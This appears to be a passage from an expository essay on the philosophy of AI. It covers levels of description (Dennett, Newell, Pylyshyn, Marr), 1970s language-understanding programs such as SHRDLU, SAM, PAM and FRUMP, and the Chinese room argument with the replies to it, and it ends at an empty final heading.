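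Dennett and Newell agreed about more than Newell supposed. Newell's claim that some circuits cannot be described as logic has the same form as Dennett's claim that some arrays of dots contain no bars. They also agreed, against Fodor, that beliefs need not be separate structures in the brain. Dennett made this plausible with a second set of pictures. He scattered dots around five centres and repeatedly changed groups of three to match the majority in each group. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no part of the process had drawn a bar. He argued that people's behaviour could likewise fit a tidy description in terms of beliefs without a tidy set of sentences producing it.

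They still disagree about whether there is one right description. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones interpreting a woman called Ella. Both predict her well and treat their own failed predictions as noise, but they ascribe different beliefs to her and sometimes disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life. Dennett held that if neither can improve his account by studying his mistakes, both patterns are real and the observer can choose between them. He thought that even with a machine, two people could agree exactly about what it will do and still disagree about which program it is running, because they disagree about which of its actions are errors.

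When a machine is built to order, its specification can settle which of two descriptions of its goal is right. Suppose a bill-paying program pays whenever the supplier's total is within £1 of its own. One clerk says it is trying to pay the exact amount and makes small mistakes. Another says it is avoiding arguments over trivial sums. If the designer wrote "ignore differences of up to £1" in the specification, the second clerk is right. But nobody wrote a specification for Ella, and McCarthy's criteria for good belief predicates may not always settle the choice between two accounts that work equally well. Newell's arguments show that a level of description can fit some systems and not others, but not that only one description at that level can fit.

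### Generalisations that disappear lower down

Pylyshyn believed in the semantic level for a different reason. He thought that some regularities exist only there. For example, people came to his lecture because they believed it would take place, and they would have stayed away if they had heard that he hadn't arrived, the building had closed, or the notice was a joke. The messages that could have convinced them, such as a poster or a telephone call, have no physical property in common, only their meaning. Like Dennett's Martians on Wall Street, a physicist who described only the sounds and marks would miss this regularity.

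Whether two systems count as the same sort of thing depends on the level at which we describe them. Marr's child and cash register are the same sort of adder if we describe their algorithm, but very different if we describe their hardware. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* says cognitive science faced the problem of deciding what counts as the same sort of thing in its infancy.

Pylyshyn's argument also lets us compare the bill program with a clerk. The clerk would react the same way to "£23", "twenty-three pounds" or a voice on the telephone. The program accepts only typed figures, so every input that means £23 has the same form. Describing the inputs' form therefore captures nearly every regularity in the program's behaviour, and describing their meaning adds little. We would have much more reason to describe a program by what its messages mean if it could read letters, listen to calls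 and notice that two of them concerned the same debt.

Unlike Dennett, Pylyshyn did not think a description only had to be short and predictive. He wrote that we can't simply choose the most convenient level for each phenomenon, because psychologists also want to relate regularities to causes. If nobody has any idea how a mechanism could produce a regularity, a generalisation about it only describes what needs explaining. His answer was that physical codes carry the content of beliefs and affect behaviour by their form. If a system has such codes, the semantic level is more than an observer's shorthand, though the claim that people have them is itself a hypothesis.

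### Marr's levels and trained networks

Nobody specifies the algorithm that a trained neural network uses, so in some ways the network is more like the brains Marr studied than like a cash register. The work Chalmers discussed in 2025 includes probes that detect a black tile in the Othello network. In Marr's terms, a probe gives evidence about representation but, like the discovery of a grandmother cell, doesn't explain why the pattern is there. The computational theory explains it. Which moves are legal depends on which tiles are on the board, so a network that has to produce legal moves will do better if it keeps track of them.

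The same division helps with language models. Training adjusts a model to predict the next word of a text. This gives us a function and a reason for computing it, from which we can work out what might be useful for the model to represent. If it has to continue a story in which someone has hidden a key, for example, keeping track of the key will improve its predictions. Researchers still have to find out whether a particular model does this, and by what steps, because many algorithms could produce similar text.

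This way of explaining a language model uses Marr's distinction between the task and the method, but not Newell's assumption of a rational agent. The explanation would be complete at Marr's top level even if the model had no goals. Saying that the model *wants* to predict the next word would repeat the mistake about the cash register, since prediction is the standard its trainers used to adjust it. Researchers have to test the model separately to learn what it does with its predictions and whether it pursues any result by different routes.

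## Programs said to understand language

The bill-paying program accepted only typed figures, so its makers could list every kind of input it would receive. Nobody can do that for English, because people can word one request in countless ways and leave parts of it unstated. In the 1970s, several AI researchers wrote programs that talked about toy blocks or answered questions about short stories, and said these programs understood what people typed. As evidence, they cited the programs' answers and the steps that produced them.

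### A table of toy blocks

Terry Winograd described SHRDLU, the program he wrote at MIT, as "a system for the computer understanding of English" in the abstract of his 1971 report, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. Two years later, in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), he put the word "understands" in quotation marks. He reasoned that a speaker's knowledge of language can't be separated from the rest of what he knows, and that nobody could give a program everything a person knows. As a compromise, he gave the program thorough knowledge of "a tiny bit of the world".

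The program's world was a simulated table with blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot hand, drawn on a television screen. A person typed commands, questions or statements, and the program replied and moved the hand. It stored the state of the table as simple facts. For example, (IS B1 BLOCK), (COLOR-OF B1 RED) and (SUPPORT B1 B2) record that B1 is a red block with B2 on top of it. Its procedures for changing the table worked by setting goals and subgoals, much as GPS did.

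The sample conversation opens with the command to pick up a big red block, which at that moment has a green block on it. SHRDLU deals with it roughly as follows:

1. The parser, the part that works out grammar, identifies a command and finds the phrase "a big red block".
2. SHRDLU turns the phrase into a small program that searches the stored facts for something that is a block, is red and is big. Because the phrase begins with "a", any such block will do.
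3. The search finds the red block, and SHRDLU sets the goal of picking it up.
4. The block has to be clear first. The procedure for clearing looks for anything on top, finds the green block, finds an empty space for it, moves it there and checks again.
5. The hand grasps the red block and lifts it, and SHRDLU prints "OK".

When the user told SHRDLU to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it didn't understand which pyramid the user meant. There were three pyramids, and the word "the" calls a procedure that looks for one particular object the speaker could have in mind.

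Every word meaning in SHRDLU was a program of this sort, so it could take account of the rest of the sentence. "Pick up" made the hand grasp and lift a single block, but "Pick up all of your toys" made it put the toys away in the box. Others later developed the idea that meanings are programs into a general theory of meaning.

The parser also checked how the objects on the table were arranged while it was still working out the grammar. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. SHRDLU first took "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object and searched the facts for it. There was no such pyramid, so the parser went back and took "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the place to put it. If the blue pyramid had been on a block, the same words would have produced a different action. This goes well beyond the paranoid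 program, which had no parser and reacted to key words.

### Five whys

While SHRDLU worked on a command, each subgoal sat beneath the goal that had called it. Winograd gives the goals that would be active if someone told the robot to grasp B1 while it was holding B2:

- grasp B1
  - get rid of B2
    - put B2 on the table
      - put B2 at a particular empty spot
        - move the hand there

To answer why it put B2 on the table, SHRDLU goes up one line and replies that it did so to get rid of B2. If the user asks why it did that, it goes up another line and describes B1 by its shape, size and colour. To answer "how" questions, it goes down from a goal to the subgoals it called. In the sample conversation, the user asks why the hand picked up a green pyramid, then keeps asking why. SHRDLU's first four answers are that it wanted to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put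 that cube on a large green one, and to build a stack, and its fifth is "because you asked me to".

Winograd commented that the system "has some understanding of its own motives." The claim has some merit, because SHRDLU explained its actions accurately by consulting a record of the goals that had produced them. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it checked its memory and replied that it couldn't explain a non-existent event. But its explanations always ended at the user's request, since it had no motive for obeying and no goal that competed with obeying.

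SHRDLU also had less access to its own procedures than its fluency suggests. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because there was no example on the table. When told to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed and replied that it couldn't. The answer to the earlier question was implicit in its procedures, but Winograd explained that the system could not examine the details of its own programs. In Cummins's terms, SHRDLU executed these procedures without believing anything they implied. McCarthy would have written the fact about pyramids as a sentence that the program could use to answer the question.

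Winograd thought the most serious gap in his program was that it lacked people's ability to interpret a remark by working out what the speaker is getting at. Suppose someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if he has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if he has just asked for the furniture polish. The grammar is the same in both cases, so to choose correctly a listener has to know that nobody mends a Coke bottle or polishes a broken table, and that spilled Coke spoils a polished surface. Winograd wrote that his program's rules covered only the tiniest bit of this knowledge.

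### What the story leaves out

At Yale, Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson introduced the *script* in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) to represent what people know about mundane situations, and *plans* for novel ones. A script is a fixed sequence of events, with roles for the people and a list of the usual objects. As Bower et al. (1979) describe the theory, each of us acquires hundreds of scripts, for such things as riding a bus or visiting the dentist.

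In the simplest version of the restaurant script, the customer goes in, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. The script can have several *tracks*. In the fast-food track, the customer pays before eating and nobody waits on him. The script also explains why a story can mention "the waitress" without having introduced her.

SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, used scripts to answer questions about stories. In one of its stories John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. He orders a lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and leaves. The story doesn't mention that he ate the lobster or paid for it. Nevertheless, when someone asked SAM whether John had paid the bill, it answered that he had. It got there in these steps:

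1. SAM translates each sentence into a notation with a small set of basic acts. One of them, PTRANS, stands for moving something from place to place. "John went into Leone's", "John walked into Leone's" and "John came into Leone's from the subway" all fit a single pattern, in which a person moves himself to the inside of a restaurant.
2. The first sentence fits a pattern in the restaurant script, so SAM brings that script into memory and makes John the customer.
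3. It matches each later sentence to a later event in the script. The lobster becomes the meal.
4. Where the story skips something, SAM follows the script's *default path* and adds the usual events. John eats, receives the check and pays it.
5. The result is a single list of events, linked by time and cause. John's paying is on the list along with the events that the story did mention, and SAM takes its answer from the list.

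SAM didn't assume that everything in the script had happened. The lecture notes *Understanding Connected Text* reproduce its answers about a story in which John orders a hot dog, learns that there are none, asks for a hamburger instead, gets a burnt one and leaves. Asked whether John had sat down, SAM answered "Probably." It also answered that he hadn't paid, because he was angry about the hamburger. The script contained an abort path for customers who give up.

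The most impressive story involved several scripts. John goes to New York by bus and takes the subway to Leone's, and on the subway somebody picks his pocket. He eats some lasagna, discovers that he can't pay, and has to wash dishes. SAM turned the story's nine sentences into a list of 56 main events, with 39 further conditions and inferences attached. Having money is one of the conditions of the restaurant script, so John's lack of money needed an explanation. SAM searched the earlier events, found the theft, and treated the unpaid check as its result, though no sentence in the story connects the two.

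SAM needed a great deal of preparation. It had three regular scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants, and the restaurant script alone ran to about 64,000 characters. It didn't yet have a fast-food track, and it couldn't represent two people doing different things at once, such as a cook making the lasagna while the wine steward pours the wine.

### A robbery explained by goals

People in stories often do things that no script covers. In 1978 Robert Wilensky, also at Yale, completed PAM, the Plan Applier Mechanism, which connected sentences through the characters' goals and their plans for achieving them. In one of PAM's stories, John wants money. He gets a gun, walks into a liquor store and tells the owner he wants some money. The owner gives it to him and John leaves.

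The story doesn't mention a threat or fear. But when asked why the shopkeeper handed over the money, PAM answered that the shopkeeper didn't want to get hurt. Asked why John left, it answered that he didn't want to get caught. To give such answers, a program has to treat robbery as a plan for getting money, the gun as a means of carrying it out, and the request as a threat. It also has to assume that shopkeepers don't want to get hurt. PAM could also retell the story from either man's point of view. In the shopkeeper's version, he was minding the store when a man came in and threatened him with a gun.

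PAM applied what Dennett calls the intentional stance to its characters, ascribing goals to John and the shopkeeper to explain what each man did. This is closer to the beliefs about other people's desires that McCarthy described than anything in SHRDLU, which kept no model of its user's wishes beyond what he had typed. A program can ascribe a fear of injury to a shopkeeper without being able to feel fear itself.

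### The news wire

SHRDLU, SAM and PAM share a weakness as evidence, because the people who wrote the programs also chose the conversations and stories. FRUMP, another Yale program, faced a harder test. *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, DeJong's doctoral thesis (1979), describes how it read stories straight from the United Press International news wire. The stories were new to both the program and its programmers. FRUMP printed summaries in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and it worked faster than the stories arrived.

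It could do this because it read very selectively. For each situation it covered, such as an earthquake, FRUMP had a *sketchy script* containing only the most important events. After choosing a script, it predicted what the article would report and looked for a reading of the words that satisfied the prediction. DeJong wrote that FRUMP continually jumped to conclusions about what the text meant. He thought this made analysis much simpler, because it is easier to find a reading that fits an expectation than to interpret an arbitrary sentence without one.

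FRUMP's best-known mistake shows the drawback of this method. A headline said that the Pope's death had shaken the western hemisphere, and FRUMP summarized this as an earthquake in the western hemisphere and the death of the Pope. The word "shakes" had presumably triggered the earthquake script, which includes a slot for a location, and "western hemisphere" could fill it. Choosing the right script was a known difficulty, and DeJong devoted two chapters of his thesis to it. He also tabulated the causes of FRUMP's errors and the scripts it confused with one another.

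FRUMP did more than spot words. A person who knew little English might make the same mistake and still understand a report of a real earthquake. But that person would probably notice that a Pope's death is odd in an earthquake story. FRUMP interpreted both halves of the headline but lacked the general knowledge to question the combination.

### What "understand" meant at Yale

DeJong defined understanding a text as creating "an unambiguous, conceptual representation" of it. The representation has to be free of the original text's words and include the events and causal relations that the text implies, even if they aren't stated.

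By this definition SAM understood the lobster story, since its list of events included the payment. We can also test whether a program meets the definition by asking it for a summary, a paraphrase or answers to questions. SAM could paraphrase the lobster story in both English and Chinese from one list of events, which a program that only rearranged English words could not do. Schank and Abelson thought the comparison with people was fair. They wrote in the introduction to *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding* (1977) that people and machines, "each in their own way", share the problem of making sense of what others tell them.

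The test is better at revealing failures than at confirming understanding. A program that says John paid after he stormed out has made a mistake, but one that says he paid for the lobster has shown only that its representation includes a payment, not how much it knows about paying. Searle took the Yale programs as his main example in 1980, and accepted for the sake of argument that their answers could be as good as a native speaker's.

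Another difficulty is that the definition describes understanding as translating a text into another notation. We don't count translating a telegram into code as understanding it unless the translator also understands the code. The Yale group could reasonably answer that SAM also uses the notation to draw conclusions. But then whether SAM understands depends on those conclusions, and it drew rather few of them.

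### Doubts inside the field

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, had already shown AI researchers how little it takes to give an impression of understanding. Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", it would find "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and reply, "What makes you think I hate you?" It would have handled any other verb the same way, even an invented one. By contrast, when SHRDLU's user asked about a "steeple", the program stopped and replied that it didn't know the word. The user defined a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU then reported that there were no steeples on the table, and built one when asked.

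Weizenbaum was shaken by how people treated ELIZA. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists, Colby among them, thought similar programs might one day treat patients. Weizenbaum's experience shows that a user's conviction that a program understands him is almost worthless as evidence, because people feel it so easily, though it doesn't rule out that some conversational programs do understand.

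Winograd also warned that a program's output can be misleading. He cited ELIZA as one of the programs that perform impressively because they attempt only a severely restricted kind of understanding. He wanted readers to judge SHRDLU by its inner workings, so he spent most of the paper describing them.

McDermott's complaint about main loops called UNDERSTAND concerned people who had looked inside a program and still deceived themselves. He also objected to networks that were supposed to represent general truths. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells his example of a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

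Winograd eventually changed his mind about the project. He moved to Stanford and continued his research on language at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, which he discussed in *Terry Allen Winograd Interview* (Winograd, 1991). In a 1980 article, "What Does It Mean to Understand Language?", he questioned the assumption behind SHRDLU that understanding a sentence means relating it to stored facts about an objective world. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that computers cannot understand language.

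Winograd and Flores concluded that what counts as water depends on the speakers' purposes and shared background, which no list of definitions captures in advance. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. He finds none, asks where it is, and is told that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The first reply was true by any dictionary definition but useless to a thirsty person, though a chemist worried about damp might have welcomed it. Winograd and Flores also held that speaking is a way of making commitments. A person who says "OK" to a request can be held to it, but when SHRDLU printed "OK", only its programmer could be answerable for it.

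The refrigerator and Coke bottle examples raise much the same difficulty. In 1973 Winograd took it as a reason to add a model of the speaker to the program, and in 1986 as a reason to give up the idea of a program that understands. The examples alone don't require the second conclusion, because a program that kept track of who was asking, and why, might well answer the thirsty person correctly. Better answers wouldn't answer the argument from commitment, but that argument seems to concern responsibility more than understanding, since a four-year-old may understand a promise before anyone would hold her to it.

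### Adding small worlds together

SHRDLU encouraged the hope that researchers could master one small domain after another and then join them. Dreyfus argued against this hope in a new 1979 introduction to his book *What Computers Can't Do*. Physicists can extend results from a simple system because the same laws hold elsewhere. He argued that a blocks world like SHRDLU's, however, leaves out everything that gives ordinary activities their meaning, so adding more such domains would never produce the world people live in.

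A user told SHRDLU that he owned the blue pyramid and the blocks that weren't red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. When he asked whether he owned the box, SHRDLU correctly deduced that he didn't, since a box supports what it contains and this one contained a pyramid. But Simon, who was sympathetic to AI, pointed out that owning something was merely a tag in SHRDLU. To understand ownership, the program would have to do things like remember how somebody had acquired a box, or react differently when asked to move somebody else's. Dreyfus quoted Simon, but thought that no list of such tests would be enough, because buying, lending, giving and stealing make sense only together, to people who have grown up with these practices.

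The same objection applied to scripts. Dreyfus observed that a program with the restaurant script could not answer questions any child could, such as whether the waitress had walked forwards or backwards to the table, or whether the customer had eaten with his mouth or his ear. A programmer could add these facts, but there would always be others that nobody had thought to include.

DeJong, who worked in the Yale laboratory, came to a related conclusion. He wrote that most language programs of the time were toys that could handle few inputs beyond the examples they were built for. Their builders claimed that a real system needed only more vocabulary and perhaps more knowledge of the world, but none of these programs had ever been extended far enough to be practical. DeJong attributed this to a theoretical problem rather than a lack of time. His solution was a program that gave up the depth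 of SHRDLU to cover more subjects.

Dreyfus was right that joining small worlds together wouldn't produce everyday understanding. His broader claim, that computers couldn't acquire such background knowledge by manipulating symbols, has held up less well. Present-day language models easily answer the questions about the waitress and the customer's ear, and nobody wrote those facts into them one by one. He could reply that answering the questions isn't the same as sharing the way of life behind them, but he had used programs' failure to answer them as his evidence.

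### Renaming every symbol

Anyone can apply McDermott's renaming test to these programs, even if they can't write code. Winograd had made the test easier to forget by replacing some of the original program's symbols with "more understandable mnemonic versions" when he printed them.

| Claim | What remains after renaming | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU moved the green block in order to clear the red one | A goal that called another goal, and a record of both | Yes |
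| SHRDLU understands "supports" | A relation G7 that changes when the hand moves things, and decides what it moves first | Largely, for blocks |
| SHRDLU understands "own" | A tag G8 that affects only answers about G8 | No |
| SAM worked out that John had paid | An event added because a stored sequence contains it | Yes, as filling in a usual step |
| SAM understands hunger | A state G9 that comes before one event and changes after it | Hardly |
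| PAM explained the shopkeeper's action by a goal | A structure that links a person to an outcome and explains his acts | Yes, as a form of explanation |

ELIZA shows that the test needs a second stage. Its code contained few impressive names, and renaming them wouldn't have changed its conversation, so the secretary would have been just as impressed. The English words she typed and read in reply misled her. So we should also replace each word that goes in or comes out with its own invented word, and see what an outsider could recover.

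The outsider could work out what many of SHRDLU's words meant by watching the screen. If "blick a dax fep wug" made the hand lift a big red block, and a slightly different command made it lift a small green one, he could compare enough commands to learn which invented word means "red". But he could not learn the word for "own" from the screen. SAM has only text input and output, so he could learn that people usually glim after they have zopped and fribbed, but he could not find out that the stories are about food.

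## The Chinese room and the AI researchers' replies

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle imagined giving SAM's job to a person who couldn't read the language of the stories. Searle argued that if the person could do the job perfectly and still not know what the stories were about, a computer that does the same job doesn't understand them either.

Searle distinguished weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI holds that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because researchers can use it to state and test hypotheses more precisely. Searle had no objection to this. He argued against strong AI, which holds that the right program gives a computer a mind. Applied to the Yale programs, strong AI implies that the machine literally understands the story and that what the machine does explains how people understand stories.

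Searle noted that Schank wasn't necessarily committed to these claims. Searle chose Schank's programs because he knew them best, and said the same arguments would apply to SHRDLU, ELIZA or any other computer simulation of human mental phenomena.

### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which characters to hand back in response to others, identifying every character by its shape. In a later version, which *Understanding the Chinese Room* quotes, one rule is to take a "squiggle-squiggle sign" from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle sign" from another.

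The people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "the program" and what he hands back "the answers". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

Suppose the story is the one about the burnt hamburger. If Searle reads it in English, he can say that the customer left without paying because he was angry. If he gets it in Chinese, he hands back characters that mean the same thing, but he doesn't know that the story has a customer in it. The argument then goes as follows:

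1. According to strong AI, anything that runs the right program understands Chinese.
2. Whatever the right program is, the man in the room can run it.
3. He doesn't come to understand Chinese by running it.
4. Nothing else in the room understands Chinese either.
5. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle conceded that some machines can think, because people are machines of a sort and they think. He also accepted that someone might build a thinking machine from other materials, and he considered it an empirical question whether silicon could replace damaged parts of a brain. He held that any mechanism that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He denied only that a machine could get these powers just by running a program.

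*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's article with commentaries and his response. The journal's editor, Stevan Harnad, had not expected much from the article. He recalled in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that Pylyshyn, an associate editor, had secured it in 1979 under an unpromising title that he, Pylyshyn and Searle all later forgot.

### Whether the system understands

Searle had already heard one objection, which he called the *systems reply*, at Berkeley. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that he is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes him, "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", so if he doesn't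 understand Chinese, the system can't either.

McCarthy disagreed. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. He wrote that everyone would agree Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but that Dr. Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding, which McCarthy did not list there.

Robert Wilensky, who had written PAM and was now at Berkeley, explained that Searle's inference fails because a system can often do things that whatever carries it out can't. For example, a computer's hardware may not be able to sort a list, although a program running on it can. If someone asked the man in Chinese whether he understood the language, the written answer would be "of course," but if someone asked him in English, he would say no. Wilensky thought the example misled people because the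 man is capable of full understanding but uses only a fraction of his abilities to move symbols around. If a device that could do nothing else replaced him, we would be less tempted to treat it and the system as one.

Searle had three answers to McCarthy and Wilensky:

- The Chinese part of the man still attaches no meaning to its symbols. The English part knows that "hamburger" means hamburger, but the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another.
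- The only reason to think that this part understands is that it answers like someone who does, and whether that is enough is the question at issue.
- By the same standard, we would have to say that the stomach understands something, since we can describe digestion as taking in and giving out information.

Wilensky was right that we can't infer what a system inside a person can do from what the person can do. Ann's immune system can distinguish a virus it has encountered before from a new one, though Ann can't. So Searle hasn't ruled out that something else in the room understands Chinese. But Wilensky admitted that the systems reply doesn't show that anything does. We need a further reason to say that the system understands.

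McCarthy's general account of ascription gave a reason to ascribe beliefs to Dr. Jekyll but not to a stomach. If we suppose that Dr. Jekyll believes the customer didn't pay, we can predict that he will say so, and we can also explain his answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Physiologists can explain a stomach without supposing that it has beliefs. Searle replied by distinguishing *intrinsic intentionality*, which belongs to actual mental states, from *observer-relative* ascriptions. Saying that President Carter believes he will win the election describes Carter's mind, while saying that the German sentence "Es regnet" means it is raining only describes how people use the sentence. Searle thought McCarthy had mistaken observer-relative ascriptions to machines for intrinsic ones.

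Dennett thought that Searle had chosen the wrong level, and wrote that he himself understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett asked which part of a person *enjoys* the pizza. This is a good reply because digestion happens in a definite part of the body and enjoyment doesn't seem to. It also suggests that understanding may belong to the whole system even when no part of it understands.

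### Whether understanding comes in degrees

Searle took as a premise that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Minsky replied that biologists might once have said that people are alive and locomotives aren't, but that modern biology does without the notion of "alive" and uses more exact ideas, such as encoding and recombination. He expected more exact ideas to replace "believe" and "understand" too. He jokingly quoted an imaginary future scientist who scores belief on a scale, with stones near zero, thermostats at 0.52 and the best human at 67.9.

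Minsky thought it a mistake to look for a single believer inside each mind. In his view, different parts of a mind interpret and misinterpret one another, and understanding comes from how they interact. He agreed that the man in Searle's room wouldn't understand Chinese very fluently, but supposed that the man and the process he carried out might each have experiences of their own. He also thought Searle's example was too clean, because the man's Chinese has no contact with anything else he knows.

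Searle answered that a future science might place people and thermostats on the same scale, but that under our present concept of belief, people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He added that however many parts a mind has, some of them must attach meaning to symbols for there to be any understanding.

Minsky's argument also applies to his own side's claims. If "understand" is too crude for science, then "SAM understands the story" is no better as a scientific claim than "SAM doesn't understand the story". Minsky could still defend the research, but not by saying that Searle's opponents were right about what programs understand.

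Searle quotes Schank's colleague Abelson as saying that people understand most things, including arithmetic, very imperfectly, so we should "be humble and give the computer the benefit of the doubt" if it performs as well as we do. Searle accepted that understanding has degrees, since he understood English stories better than French ones. But he thought that he clearly understood no Chinese at all, and that humility is no reason to credit a machine with understanding. Abelson's point does apply to people who get sums right by rote and can't explain them, but the man in the room knows far less than they do, because he doesn't know that the characters stand for anything in particular.

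### More knowledge, or eyes and hands

Schank, whose programs Searle had attacked, conceded more than any of the other AI researchers. He placed himself in the weak AI camp "with a will to move to the strong side", and wrote that none of his group's programs truly understood yet. He did not ascribe beliefs to thermostats, car engines or computers either. But he defended his programs as explanations of human thinking. Psychologists had tested the idea of a script on people and found support for it, and he thought the only way to check a theory of something as complicated as understanding was to run it as a program.

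McCarthy was closer to Searle than to Schank on whether a program can be a theory of understanding. He wrote that we should not regard a program that understands as a theory of understanding, any more than we regard a man who understands as one, and that it can only illustrate a theory.

Schank ended by asking who understands in the Chinese room. He answered that Searle doesn't, and neither does the hardware of the computer or the brain, but the AI researcher who wrote the rules does. Schank may have been partly joking, but his answer comes close to conceding the argument, because it means that the program's answers make sense only thanks to somebody else's understanding.

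Other commentators thought that understanding required a larger program. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, of the University of Sussex, pointed out that reading a sentence may change a person's plans, long-term memory or mood. They argued that a process with the same form as part of human understanding would not count as understanding unless it could affect such things. Searle replied that he could repeat the thought experiment with their program, however large. He grouped their comment with several similar ones under the heading "Wait till next year", and said that his objection would hold against any program.

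In the *robot reply*, which Searle had heard at Yale, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with what they stand for. Searle answered that this concedes that a program alone isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined the man from the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand Chinese.

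Pylyshyn gave a better argument for the robot reply. He agreed that if a computer only handles symbols, we have great freedom in interpreting them, and can read the same states as numbers, letters or descriptions of a scene. But if the machine has sensors, acts in the world and can draw inferences, it is far from obvious that a second interpretation would still make sense of what it does. He also argued that the meaning isn't only ours just because we worked out the interpretation. Searle replied that what matters is whether the system has any intrinsic intentionality for our interpretation to match, not how much freedom we have in interpreting it.

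Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but thought that the right causal links between symbols and things would be. Searle asked him to suppose that egg foo yung causes the symbol for it to appear in the room. Either the man doesn't learn what the symbol means, and the link has added nothing, or he does learn, and his understanding consists of more than the symbol and its cause.

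This answer again depends on looking for understanding in the man. If we look at the whole robot, the man's ignorance of the camera doesn't settle whether the robot understands, just as Ann can understand without any single part of her brain knowing that it is connected to her eyes. So the robot reply is stronger when combined with the systems reply. The fish-tank box shows why the connection to the world matters, because we needed to know how its sensor was connected to the water to tell whether it believed the water was hot or cold.

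### Simulating a brain

In the *brain simulator reply*, the program copies the firing of every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. If this machine doesn't understand the story, it seems that the Chinese speaker doesn't either. Searle answered by replacing the man's slips of paper with water pipes. The man opens and closes valves according to the rules, and each connection in the pipes corresponds to a connection between cells in the speaker's brain. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese, since they copy the pattern of firing but not what the cells cause.

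Pylyshyn described a harder case, in which surgeons gradually replace your brain cells with circuit chips that have the same inputs and outputs. He wrote that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep speaking exactly as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it.

Searle protested that he had never claimed to prove that chips couldn't have intentionality. He said they might if they had the right causal powers, but running the right program wouldn't by itself give them those powers. This corrects Pylyshyn's account, but if the patient talks in the same way throughout, it is hard to say what experiment would reveal whether the chips had the right powers. Minsky similarly asked how Searle would distinguish genuine intentions from an imitation that behaved identically.

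The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a Chinese woman whose nerve cells can no longer trigger each other, and a demon who stimulates each one at the right moment. She still understands Chinese, although her cells have apparently lost the powers that Searle thought essential. Searle replied that they still had those powers and only needed help from the demon.

Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist, called Searle's paper "one of the wrongest, most infuriating articles" he had ever read. According to Searle, Hofstadter argued that since physical processes follow rules, a mind that comes from a brain comes from formal processes. Searle accepted this only in the sense that it is also true of milk and sugar. A program can describe how they are made, but it can't make them.

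Wilensky saw that these disagreements depend on whether understanding is a physical process or a logical activity. Searle had remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us wet. Wilensky answered that a simulation preserves some properties of a thing and not others. A simulation won't understand anything if understanding is a physical process like digestion, but if understanding is a logical activity, a simulation that preserves its logic will really understand, just as a simulated cash register gives a real total. Neither man had a proof either way. Searle relied on the man in the room to show that understanding isn't purely logical, so much of his case against the brain simulator depends on his answer to the systems reply.

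### What the argument would refute

If Searle is right, running their programs is not enough to make SHRDLU and SAM literally understand English. But some of their builders' claims would still hold. DeJong had defined understanding a text as producing an unambiguous representation of it, and the man in the room can produce one if the rules tell him how. Searle could only answer that this is not what people usually mean by understanding.

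The argument does less damage to Newell and Simon's hypothesis than one might expect. They claimed that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligent *action*, and Searle granted that the room could act as well as a native speaker, at least in answering questions. He disputed their other claim, that designation underlies meaning, because the man can use the rules to access every list in the room without knowing what any of them is about.

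McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs also survive in part. Saying that the room believes the customer left angry would be useful because it predicts the room's answers, and Searle could accept the ascription as observer-relative. He would deny only that the room actually has a belief, the same point on which he and McCarthy had disagreed about thermostats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a sophisticated robot might have a dog's consciousness, desires and beliefs without understanding language. So a machine's failure to understand Chinese doesn't by itself settle whether it has beliefs.

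Newell's knowledge level is even less vulnerable to Searle's argument, because we can predict the room's answers from what we would say it knows and wants. The argument gives us reason to doubt that symbol systems can explain the aboutness that Newell took for granted, but not to doubt those predictions.

### Where the dispute stands

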